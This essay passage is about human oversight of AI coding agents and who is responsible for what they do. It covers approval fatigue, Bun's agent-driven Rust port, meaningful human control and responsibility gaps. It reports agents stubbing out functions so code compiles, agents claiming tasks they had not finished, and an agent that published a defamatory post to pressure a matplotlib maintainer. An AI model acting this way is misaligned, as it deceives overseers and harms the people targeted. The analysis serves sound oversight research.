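Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" over and over stop paying attention to what they are approving. Some users avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sealed environment where it can do little damage. Others turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

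According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

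The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to promote auto mode, in which an automated classifier approves or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding human approval would have achieved very little in this test.

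As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of that study, adds that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way can work well when the problem is visible, as when an agent starts deleting the wrong folder, but users are unlikely to interrupt a step that looks routine.

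Users treat plans quite differently from commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably requests for small changes, but people clearly do push back when they are asked what they want and saying no only means another draft.

Paying more attention to permission prompts would not have helped the clinic. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a careful person would look for much the same things. Creating a file that defines a patient table doesn't fit any of these categories.

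### One engineer and a million lines

The port of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, is an extreme case of one person supervising more work than he could read. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used about 50 agent workflows to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

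In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. The final pull request added just over a million lines. He would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to read each line once during those 11 days. G was far above the threshold, whatever the value of τ.

Sumner decided to attempt the port, to translate everything at once, and to keep the old structure instead of letting the agents redesign it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, read over the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. After that he mostly supervised. For instance, when he asked for the code to compile, agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions for the whole workflow.

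Sumner relied on tests to establish whether the new code behaved like the old. Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could run unchanged on the Rust version. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner sampled their reviews, read a lot of the code beside the original and confirmed that the tests were really running. He merged the port once the tests passed on every platform.

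He couldn't have explained every line, but nobody asked him to approve every line. He answered for the port as a whole, so one of the assumptions behind the responsibility vacuum didn't hold. He also had much better grounds for confidence than the clinic manager. The old program and its thousands of existing tests already established how the new one should behave, so the agents had few important questions left to answer, and he knew the original well enough to spot a bad translation.

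Some of the agents' choices got through anyway. Bun keeps a list of long filenames that grows in blocks. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary stand-in for the original block size of 2,048, and said so in a comment. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded. Sumner counts 19 such regressions, all since fixed.

He also kept the option of going back by treating merging and releasing as separate decisions. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, examined his copy of Claude Code on 19 July and found signs that it already ran on the Rust version, while Bun's latest numbered release was still the Zig version from 12 May. Ordinary Bun users could stay on the old version, though Claude Code's users were already running the new one. Going back gets harder as the team fixes bugs in the Rust code and restructures it. By July, the Rust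 version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release.

The port also opened the option of changing languages. Sumner writes that choosing a language used to be a one-way decision for a project like Bun. He estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and the agents did it for about $165,000 at list prices.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, distinguishes three ways an agent's requests for approval can fail. The essay is one contributor's proposal on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, not an official position. Valente uses "interposition" to mean that the agent stands between a person and the world, so the person's intentions pass through it before anything happens.

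An agent that asks about everything causes approval fatigue. One that asks too little takes serious steps without approval, as when a user says "handle my inbox" and the agent sends a reply committing her to a meeting. An agent can also make refusal impractical through screen design, the wording of the options, timing or accumulated momentum. Valente calls this agency laundering and considers it the most serious failure, because the user's consent is on record even though the agent effectively made the decision.

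Valente suggests looking for it in patterns of approval, such as very fast answers, almost no variation in what people choose, and similar approval rates for very different high-stakes actions. But a tired user who clicks through everything would leave the same pattern. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what would have happened if the user had refused. Valente presents no data on how often any of these failures occurs.

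This kind of momentum can arise without manipulative design. If an agent asks about the patient identifier only after building the login, the import and the reception screen, the manager may have to say yes even if the question is neutral.

### When an approval is a choice

Approving something is a choice only if the person could reasonably have refused. They need a live alternative, time to consider it, enough knowledge to distinguish it from the proposal, and the ability to refuse without consequences they can't accept. An approval can meet some of these conditions and not others. A developer facing a permission prompt can usually refuse with almost no consequences, but after a hundred prompts she no longer takes the time to consider each one. A developer reading a plan has most of what she needs, provided the plan includes the decision that matters.

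When the clinic launched, the manager had time and could still have afforded the rework, but she didn't know there was anything to refuse. By the time she knew, after the family's complaint, the change cost more than she could spare.

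## Whether instructions given at the start amount to control

Since the clinic manager's approval came too late to be much of a choice, any control she had over the booking system must have come from her opening request. People control some things this way. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address decides where the taxi goes, even though she doesn't choose the route.

Philosophers judge such cases by a standard called meaningful human control, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They also hold that a person can control a system from far away and long before it acts. Wood (2025)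 similarly argues that limits and targeting parameters set beforehand can keep control of weapons clear without live supervision. Control by instruction is therefore possible in principle, but it is harder for a manager who doesn't know about a problem than for a commander who knows what to forbid.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different, a definition adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury changes with the temperature of a room but not with its humidity.

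The manager asked for a system without passwords. If she had wanted passwords, the agent would have built a different login, so the system tracks that preference. If she had instead run a counselling service that keeps one file per household, she would have had no reason to keep relatives' records apart, but given the same request, the agent would presumably have built the same database. The system therefore doesn't track her reason for keeping them apart.

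The system must also respond to the relevant facts. The agent would have filed patients by mobile number whether or not local families shared phones, so in a town where nobody shares one, the records would be correct only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same defect. It successfully told wolves from huskies, but it did this by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

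The condition allows the reasons to be those of any human along the chain, including designers and legislators. The kind of reason also matters. If the relevant reasons are the considerations that actually moved the manager, the system may have responded to all of them, because she had never thought about shared phones. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must instead track normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action. On this view, the risk of mixing up allergy notes was always a reason against using mobile numbers, and the system failed to respond to it. This seems the better reading, because on the other one, the less a person had thought about, the more easily a system would count as being under her control.

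According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but the weighing may not favour any single option. This could happen with Mukherjee and Chang's imagined climate researcher, if an econometric and a sociopolitical analysis would serve the user equally well. The agent would then have no correct answer to find, and the user would not have chosen the analysis it produced. The patient identifier was probably an easier case, since a hidden record number would have required nothing extra from patients.

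### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must recognise that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

These two kinds of awareness can easily belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. At the clinic, the manager knew that patients would complain to her, but she didn't know what the identifier did. The agent's developers may well have known that it guesses when its instructions leave gaps, but they didn't know about this clinic.

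Making someone formally responsible for the system would not have fixed this. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski notes that declaring the car's safety driver responsible would not be enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The clinic manager had the authority to stop the launch but could not see why she should.

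How much she would have to understand is less clear. As Kozlovski points out, the condition could require knowing how the system typically behaves or knowing its inner logic. Knowing typical behavior is too little, since the manager knew how a typical booking went, but hardly anyone who commissions software would qualify if they had to know its inner logic. To prevent a responsibility cascade, somebody needs to know which outcomes the design has made hard to reach, and they can know that without reading all the code.

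Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a pilot, who should check before entering a cockpit that its systems will let him do what he ought to do. He can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers and mechanics. The clinic manager could likewise have paid a developer to review the database before the agent built on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

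### Proximal and distal reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places the reasons behind an action on a scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more complex and further from the action, such as her plan to get home safely or, further still, the norms and values of her society. A single right turn may serve her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home and her wish to be rested for work the next day.

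A system can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. In 2016, a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and its driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But it had no way to act on his distal intention to arrive safely when he and its sensors both failed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that such a car could slow down and stop in the emergency lane once its driver has ignored repeated warnings.

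Suppose the clinic manager had also told the agent to keep the work cheap and quick. Behind her whole request was a more distant reason, which was that the clinic must be able to reach every patient about their own care. The agent could respond to "cheap and quick" at every step and still build a system that fails some patients:

| Step | Why the mobile number is cheap and quick | What happens to relatives who share a phone |
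|---|---|---|
| Database | The clinic already has the numbers | They can't have separate records |
| Import | Numbers are easier to match than names and birth dates | Their old visits end up in one history |
| Login | Nobody has to store or reset passwords | Each can open the other's appointments |
| Reminders | The number is already in the record | A text about one person's visit may carry the other's name |
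| Reception screen | The database already files patients by number | The receptionist sees one patient instead of two |

A reviewer who asked only whether each step achieved its purpose cheaply and quickly would approve all five. To find the fault, she would have to ask whether the whole system could reach every patient, and know enough about the patients to answer.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn against calling someone in control when she is "holding very loose reins", meaning that the system carries out her general plan through processes she doesn't really understand or control. A taxi passenger also sets only a general plan, but she is protected because her driver has to obey traffic laws and she can see whether she has arrived.

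Such protections can come from people the user never meets. If a regulator required medical software to give every patient a separate identifier, and the agent followed the rule, the manager would have got the right database without learning anything about databases. Another option is to change the surroundings so that the difficult case never arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The clinic could register only patients who have a number of their own, but then it would turn away some people it is meant to serve.

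### Setting the terms in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop these ideas for AI agents. They distinguish reactive oversight, in which a person steps in when something looks wrong, from anticipatory oversight, in which the person sets the terms before the agent starts. They would keep reactive oversight but argue that it reaches a limit with agents.

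Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, delegating saves her very little time. If she only reviews the overall pattern occasionally, she finds problems after they have done harm. Over one week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would never have agreed to this, but no single refusal would have alerted her.

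The clinic's problem is slightly different because one early choice caused most of the damage. To prevent that damage, somebody had to recognise the choice when the agent made it.

Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's work on how people supervise automated machinery. In his account, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring a fast agent closely defeats the purpose of using one, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. The plan takes the form of what they call a normative agenda, a written and revisable statement of the terms on which the agent acts. It has four kinds of content, shown here with invented entries for the clinic:

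- Purposes are what the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first in a conflict. Accurate records matter more than an early opening date.
- Authorisation boundaries are limits on what the agent may do and use. It may read the old appointment book but not alter it.
- Considerations are the values and norms to weigh when specific rules don't settle a case. A patient's history concerns that patient alone.
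- Escalation triggers are the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. It must stop before any choice that would take more than a day to undo.

The agenda doesn't have to be complete, and Baum and colleagues doubt that it could be, because new facts can overturn a sensible rule. For instance, a rule that the research leader's agent declines unsolicited media requests shouldn't apply when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Some of the agenda comes with a person's role. A clinic manager already has a duty to keep patients' records separate before she writes anything down.

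Roles also help with a problem Veluwenkamp raises about his own view. If a normative reason is a reason for everybody, a system that tracks it isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that confidentiality binds the manager as head of this clinic, which makes it her reason in particular. They accept that this restricts the account to cases where someone holds such a role.

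A written agenda controls an agent only if something makes the agent follow it. That can be the model's training, restrictions inside the agent's decision process, or outside barriers such as sealed environments and automatic monitors.

After each run, the person compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. This can reveal expectations she never put into words, as when the research leader discovers how much mentoring matters to her. It can also reveal conflicts that the agenda didn't resolve, and it gives other people affected by the agent's work a chance to object. Baum and colleagues call the cycle of specification, runtime and inspection a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

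The spiral suits an email agent better than a one-off project. New messages arrive every week, so a revised agenda soon improves the agent's work, although it can't restore the meetings the students have already lost. The clinic builds its booking system only once, and by the end the identifier is hard to change. If a manager first inspects the system when it is finished, what she learns will mainly help her next project.

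Baum and colleagues do allow for much shorter cycles, including an agent that flags a step for review before committing to it. Someone inspecting the database right after the agent created it could have changed the identifier in minutes, so the timing of inspections matters as much as their quality. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) describes the same difficulty across whole societies, where widely used technologies such as cars become entrenched and hard to change. Kuilman argues that this makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve.

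### Where the clinic's failure belongs

Baum and colleagues identify four ways this kind of oversight can fail, each tied to a part of the cycle, and say who must answer for each failure. The clinic examples are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The person who set it | The request doesn't say who counts as one patient |
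| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider | The software accepts a list of permitted commands and drops the sentence about separate records |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda | The provider | The agent has the sentence but still merges relatives' records |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda | The person who skipped it, or the provider if the records are unusable | The manager tests one patient with one phone |

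The actual case was mainly a specification failure. The manager gave the agent purposes and a few constraints, but didn't mention separate records or any point at which it should stop. There was also an inspection failure, partly because the log was no use to her. Baum and colleagues hold that records must be manageable for the person who has to inspect them, and that a million correct justifications that no human can read are not enough.

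Even if this was a specification failure, she may not have been at fault. Baum and colleagues treat such failures as negligence, judged by what one could reasonably expect of the person, but they excuse ignorance that she could not reasonably have been expected to overcome.

The four types are weak here because none specifically covers an agent that silently answers a question the agenda left open. If the agenda's author specified when to stop and the agent carries on, that is a compliance failure. If the author didn't, the author is blamed for the gap, even though only the agent could have noticed that it was guessing.

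An escalation trigger could reduce this problem, because the manager can write one without knowing about shared phones. For example, a rule to stop before any choice that would take more than a day to undo would cover the choice of identifier. But the agent would have to recognise an ordinary-looking patient table as such a choice. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested asked barely more often when a mistake could reach a live system, although nobody had given them a rule like this. Baum and colleagues also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed that they had not.

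### The client and the architect

A client who hires an architect can't follow the intermediate choices either. She may not know that the position of a drain determines where a bathroom can go, yet nobody concludes that she has lost control of her house. So the manager's ignorance of databases doesn't by itself show that she lost control of the booking system. A freelance developer might also have used mobile numbers, and the father and daughter would have been no better off.

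Baum and colleagues answer a similar point about managers and their staff, though they don't discuss architects. The management writer Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals and limits, leave people to do the work, and assess the results. Baum and colleagues argue that this works because the two sides share an understanding that they can check. The subordinate has absorbed professional values through training and learned how the organisation does things. If he starts to misread what the manager wants, she can ask whether he sees why something matters, and correct him in conversation. They argue that none of these channels is reliably available with an AI agent, so people have to write down what they would otherwise leave to shared background. Of these channels, an architect has training and conversation, but she doesn't know her client's organisation from the inside.

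The claim about conversation looks too strong for current agents, at least within a single project. Agents can present and discuss their plans, and Claude Code's users often send plans back, so people do steer the work through these exchanges. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents also completed far more tasks when they could question the client first.

Baum and colleagues are more convincing when they say that conversation isn't guaranteed to correct an agent's underlying dispositions. This matters most to people who delegate repeatedly. A developer who has once had to separate the histories of two patients who shared a phone will probably ask about shared phones on the next job, but an agent may again assume that each patient has their own unless someone has recorded the lesson where the agent will read it.

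A conversation also covers only what one side or the other raises, and a good architect mentions the drain without being asked. Language models have learned from a lot of professional writing, and their consistent product choices suggest that they have picked up common practice. Noticing that a particular client is an exception is harder. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models handled neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from a noisy context. Newer models may do better. Researchers could test this by giving agents and human developers the same brief, with an old appointment book in which some patients share a number, and counting how many raise the problem before building anything.

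Under the tracing condition, an architect differs from an agent however well the agent converses. The architect understands the drains and knows that people will hold her to account for them, so she meets the condition and her client can remain ignorant. When an agent does the architect's work, nobody automatically takes her place. If the clinic had hired a freelance developer, the records might still have merged, but someone would normally have understood the database and had to explain it. The manager could fill this gap by paying a developer to review the agent's design, provided the developer actually reads it.

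### An illusion of control

An agenda written in advance might also make matters worse. A clinic with ten pages of principles, a review schedule and a folder of signed reports looks well supervised, whether or not these affect what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so some organisations will have a reason to produce the paperwork even if they do nothing else.

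Baum and colleagues give three replies. First, an agenda that states reasons is recognisably different from a checklist. Second, reading an agent's whole course of action is different from keeping records of it. Third, the person in charge still owes an explanation for any harm within her role, even if she was not at fault, so completing the procedure doesn't release her from that duty. They claim only that this makes the illusion identifiable, not that it prevents it.

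Someone still has to look for it, and a well-written agenda can be useless. "Treat each patient's data with care, because patients trust us" includes a reason, but it probably wouldn't have changed the identifier. A duty to explain gives the manager a motive to take the agenda seriously, but she still wouldn't know whether it works.

Baum and colleagues suspect that current agents don't meet their account's technical requirements: people must be able to express the agenda as reasons, compare the agent's actions with it, and rely on revisions taking effect. They conclude that people should hold off using high-risk systems that need this kind of oversight but can't yet support it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave to future research how people write agendas in practice and how well they keep up with inspections.

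Tracking could offer a more direct way to detect the illusion. Baum and colleagues hold that an agenda works only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour, and they suggest testing drafts in simulated runs. Because an agent's choices can vary from run to run, a developer could have it build the clinic's database 20 times with the instruction "every patient must have a separate record" and 20 times without it. If the agent used mobile numbers as the identifier equally often in both sets, the instruction would have no detectable effect on that choice. The runs would need no real patient data, so nobody would have to untangle records afterwards. But the developer can only test instructions that someone has thought of, and in the clinic's case nobody had thought of this one.

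## Who is morally responsible for the outcome

If the father and daughter at the clinic ask who is to blame for their merged record, some philosophers would reply that perhaps nobody is. Applied to the clinic, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person is fully responsible for an outcome only if she controlled the choice that led to it and knew, or could have known, where that choice might lead.
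2. When the manager approved the system, she had neither real control over the choice of identifier nor any knowledge of it.
3. When she wrote her request, she could have settled the identifier herself, but she could not foresee that relatives would end up with one record.
4. No other person had both control and knowledge.
5. So nobody is fully responsible for the merged records.

"Responsible" here means blameworthy. Nobody disputes that the manager helped cause the outcome or that she had a duty to keep records separate. The word "fully" matters because several people could each deserve a little blame without anyone deserving blame for the whole harm. The argument goes beyond the responsibility vacuum at the moment of approval because it also covers every earlier moment.

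Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), writing about machines that keep learning while in use, so that neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do. He thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and accepting harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose bad targets, the commander did not choose this target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

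Neither author holds the machine morally responsible, and most philosophers still agree. Some point to its lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, that an AI system is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose to act differently. The clinic's software could have used record numbers if its model had produced different text, but in their view that isn't the kind of alternative that makes someone blameworthy.

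### Going back to the decision to delegate

One reply is to trace blame back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver. The manager freely chose to hand the work to an agent.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, defends a version of this reply with a thought experiment. A car factory is fully automated, except that a person must press a button to start each production cycle. In a normal cycle, the robots build the car according to the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. In another cycle, a part is missing. The robots make a substitute out of other parts instead of halting, and the finished car works but differs from the design. Calderonio allows that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for this car, especially if it injures someone. He also denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program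 that already allowed for such adaptation.

The clinic's agent did much the same as these robots when it filled the gap in the manager's request with phone numbers.

Calderonio holds the person who starts a machine responsible because the machine, however capable, does nothing until somebody starts it and can't refuse. Sparrow's commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous system might make mistakes, so in Calderonio's view he had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. The machine's inability to refuse also explains why the manager can't pass the blame to it as she might to an employee. Delegating a task to another person normally transfers responsibility for it because that person accepts the task. Someone forced to do it takes on no such responsibility, and Calderonio considers a program that can't refuse to be in a similar position.

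He claims in one passage to narrow the gap and in another to offer an argument that could close it. He also calls the robots' improvised part unforeseeable but the weapon's mistakes foreseeable, although in both cases a machine did something nobody had specified. These last two claims are consistent only if foreseeing that something might go wrong is enough for blame.

In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas gives a reason to doubt that responsibility can always be traced to an earlier decision. He describes Jeff, who sets out as a teenager to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, Jeff is a manager who lays off employees rudely and without a thought for their feelings. If he can no longer help behaving this way, tracing has to find the fault in his teenage decision. But as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people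 off. Jeff had control over that decision but lacked foresight, and so did the manager who wrote the request.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the teenager did not have to foresee the layoffs. He could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and they think that is enough.

So the dispute is about how specific foresight has to be. The manager could have predicted that something might go wrong, but blaming her on that basis would mean blaming everyone who hires a builder or uses a tool. Nobody could have predicted that this father and daughter would share a record, and requiring foresight that specific would excuse most careless people. A more useful prediction, between these two, is that the agent will settle some question about patients that she hasn't thought of, and that the answer may be hard to undo. Someone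 who can foresee that much has a reason to take a particular precaution, such as asking the agent to list its hard-to-reverse decisions before it builds on them.

This seems the right level to require, because it identifies something the manager could have done differently. Whether she could have foreseen it depends on what people in her position know about agents. A programmer who uses one every day would know that it guesses, while a manager commissioning her first system might think of it as an ordinary product. Ignorance will become a weaker excuse as more people learn how agents handle open questions, so within a few years it could be careless to make a request that was once blameless.

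### What the manager should have known

At the launch, the manager could still have said no, but she didn't know the facts that would have made her do so. Ignorance doesn't always excuse. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a premature infant with a treatment that a recent journal article had shown to be dangerous. He didn't know this only because he hadn't kept up with his reading. Smith separates his earlier failure to read from the treatment he later gave in ignorance, and asks how far blame for the failure extends to the treatment.

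If the manager failed earlier, it was by testing the system as only one patient and not asking anyone at reception what might go wrong. Her duty to keep patients' records separate gave her a reason to check.

Gideon Rosen would still excuse the manager. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), he argues that a person who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. If she failed to inform herself without realising that this was wrong, the same test applies to that failure. Her blame must therefore trace back to a moment when she knowingly did something wrong, and such moments are rare and hard to identify. The manager never decided against speaking to the receptionist while believing that she ought to.

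Rosen's standard would excuse much ordinary negligence. A nurse who forgets to check a wristband before giving a drug doesn't knowingly do wrong, yet most people would say she is at fault, because the check was part of her job and she was able to do it. Hospitals have taught nurses to check wristbands for decades, but no comparable routine exists for people who order software from an agent, so it is unclear how much a careful manager at the clinic would have done. A single test booking seems too little for a system that stores allergy notes, so the manager may be modestly at fault, though this falls far short of blame for everything that followed.

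### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In a real case from February 2026, the person in charge of the agent had much less excuse. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. The proposal responded to a task marked as suitable for beginners, and Willison (2026) found it clearly AI-generated. It came from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, which is software for AI agents that can act on their own. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

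In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting its code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing up this task for a newcomer than it would have taken him to do it. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

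The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software by itself. The operator told the agent to schedule its own reminders, answer comments and blog often. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials on either side of it suggest a missing "not".

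A settings file described the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not stand down or let anyone intimidate it. The file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, with the note that "everything else is fair game". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared.

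Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh has no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and he notes that the operator has an incentive to play down their part. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. As evidence for the first possibility, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

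If the operator ordered the post, there is no responsibility gap, because the operator had control and knowledge. If the agent acted alone, the operator still had control, since they could message it or shut it down at any time. They did not know about the post mainly because they had told the agent to stop asking, which makes them more like Smith's doctor than the clinic manager. The operator also had enough foresight on any reasonable standard, because an agent told to argue back, publish often and consult nobody will probably publish something unfair about someone eventually. The operator would be less at fault if the agent had added the combative lines itself, though the operator had left the file open to such changes.

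Once the agent reported the angry reaction to the post, the operator could no longer claim ignorance. The operator replied only that the agent should "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack. The operator is to blame for that delay, whoever was at fault for writing the post.

The image of the start button fits this case poorly, because the agent worked from reminders it had scheduled itself and no one had to trigger the attack. Calderonio could reply that someone had still started the agent. But the longer an agent runs on its own schedule, the less we can tell from that first decision who is to blame for any particular thing it does.

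### Designers and the problem of many hands

If the manager deserves only a little blame, other people might deserve the rest. Porter and colleagues describe AI as a severe case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a system that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. Dennis Thompson used the phrase in 1980 for government, where so many officials may contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have made it.

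The manager and the receptionist together had the authority and the knowledge to prevent the harm, so someone might object that the clinic itself is to blame. Many philosophers accept that institutions can be moral agents. Porter and colleagues accept a weak form of this view, in which an institution's moral agency consists only in that of its members. On that view, blaming the clinic means finding a member who should have brought the authority and knowledge together. The manager is the obvious candidate, because arranging for staff to consult one another is part of running a clinic.

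The agent's developers, by contrast, had never heard of this clinic. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for what an autonomous system does to blaming parents for what their grown children do. Calderonio objects that an AI system, unlike a grown child, depends on human input for everything it does. This doesn't quite justify blaming the programmers, because the input comes from users.

A better case against the developers comes from the number of people they serve. The manager could foresee only that her own project might go wrong. A company whose agent works on a million projects can be practically certain that the agent will guess badly in some of them, and that some of those guesses will be hard to undo. It can also find out roughly how often, by running tests like those in which agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could reach a live system. So the company can foresee the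 kind of harm, and it controls how readily the agent asks questions. This doesn't show that the developers did wrong, because an agent that asks about everything is of little use. But if they could have made the agent stop before harmful guesses and still kept it useful, and they didn't, then they had both control and relevant knowledge, and the claim that no other person did is false.

### Decision procedures without a gap

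Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, formalize part of this problem by modeling a group decision as a series of moves by different agents, who may be people, companies or AI systems. In their model, an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A harmful path with no responsible agent belongs to the responsibility gap, and a procedure is gap-free if it has no such path.

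Their example has three factories and three lakes, A, B and C. The first factory must dump its waste in A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in A or C. They choose in that order, and each sees the earlier choices. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die.

| First | Second | Third | Result | Who could have guaranteed safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | All fish survive | – |
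| B | C | A | All fish survive | – |
| A | B | A | Fish die in A | The third factory |
| B | C | C | Fish die in C | The third factory |
| A | C | A or C | Fish die in A or C | Nobody |
| B | B | A or C | Fish die in B | Nobody |

Suppose the first factory chooses A and the second chooses C. The third then kills fish whatever it does. The second factory could have chosen B, but that would not have guaranteed safety, because the third might then have chosen A. Four of the six harmful outcomes are like this. One could still blame the second factory for making harm unavoidable, which Mohsen and Naumov treat as a separate form of responsibility.

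Reassigning the decisions can close the gap. If one company runs the second and third factories, it can always respond to the first factory's choice by sending the remaining waste to the other two lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Putting the first and second factories under one company doesn't help, because the third still chooses last and can cause fish to die whatever the other two do.

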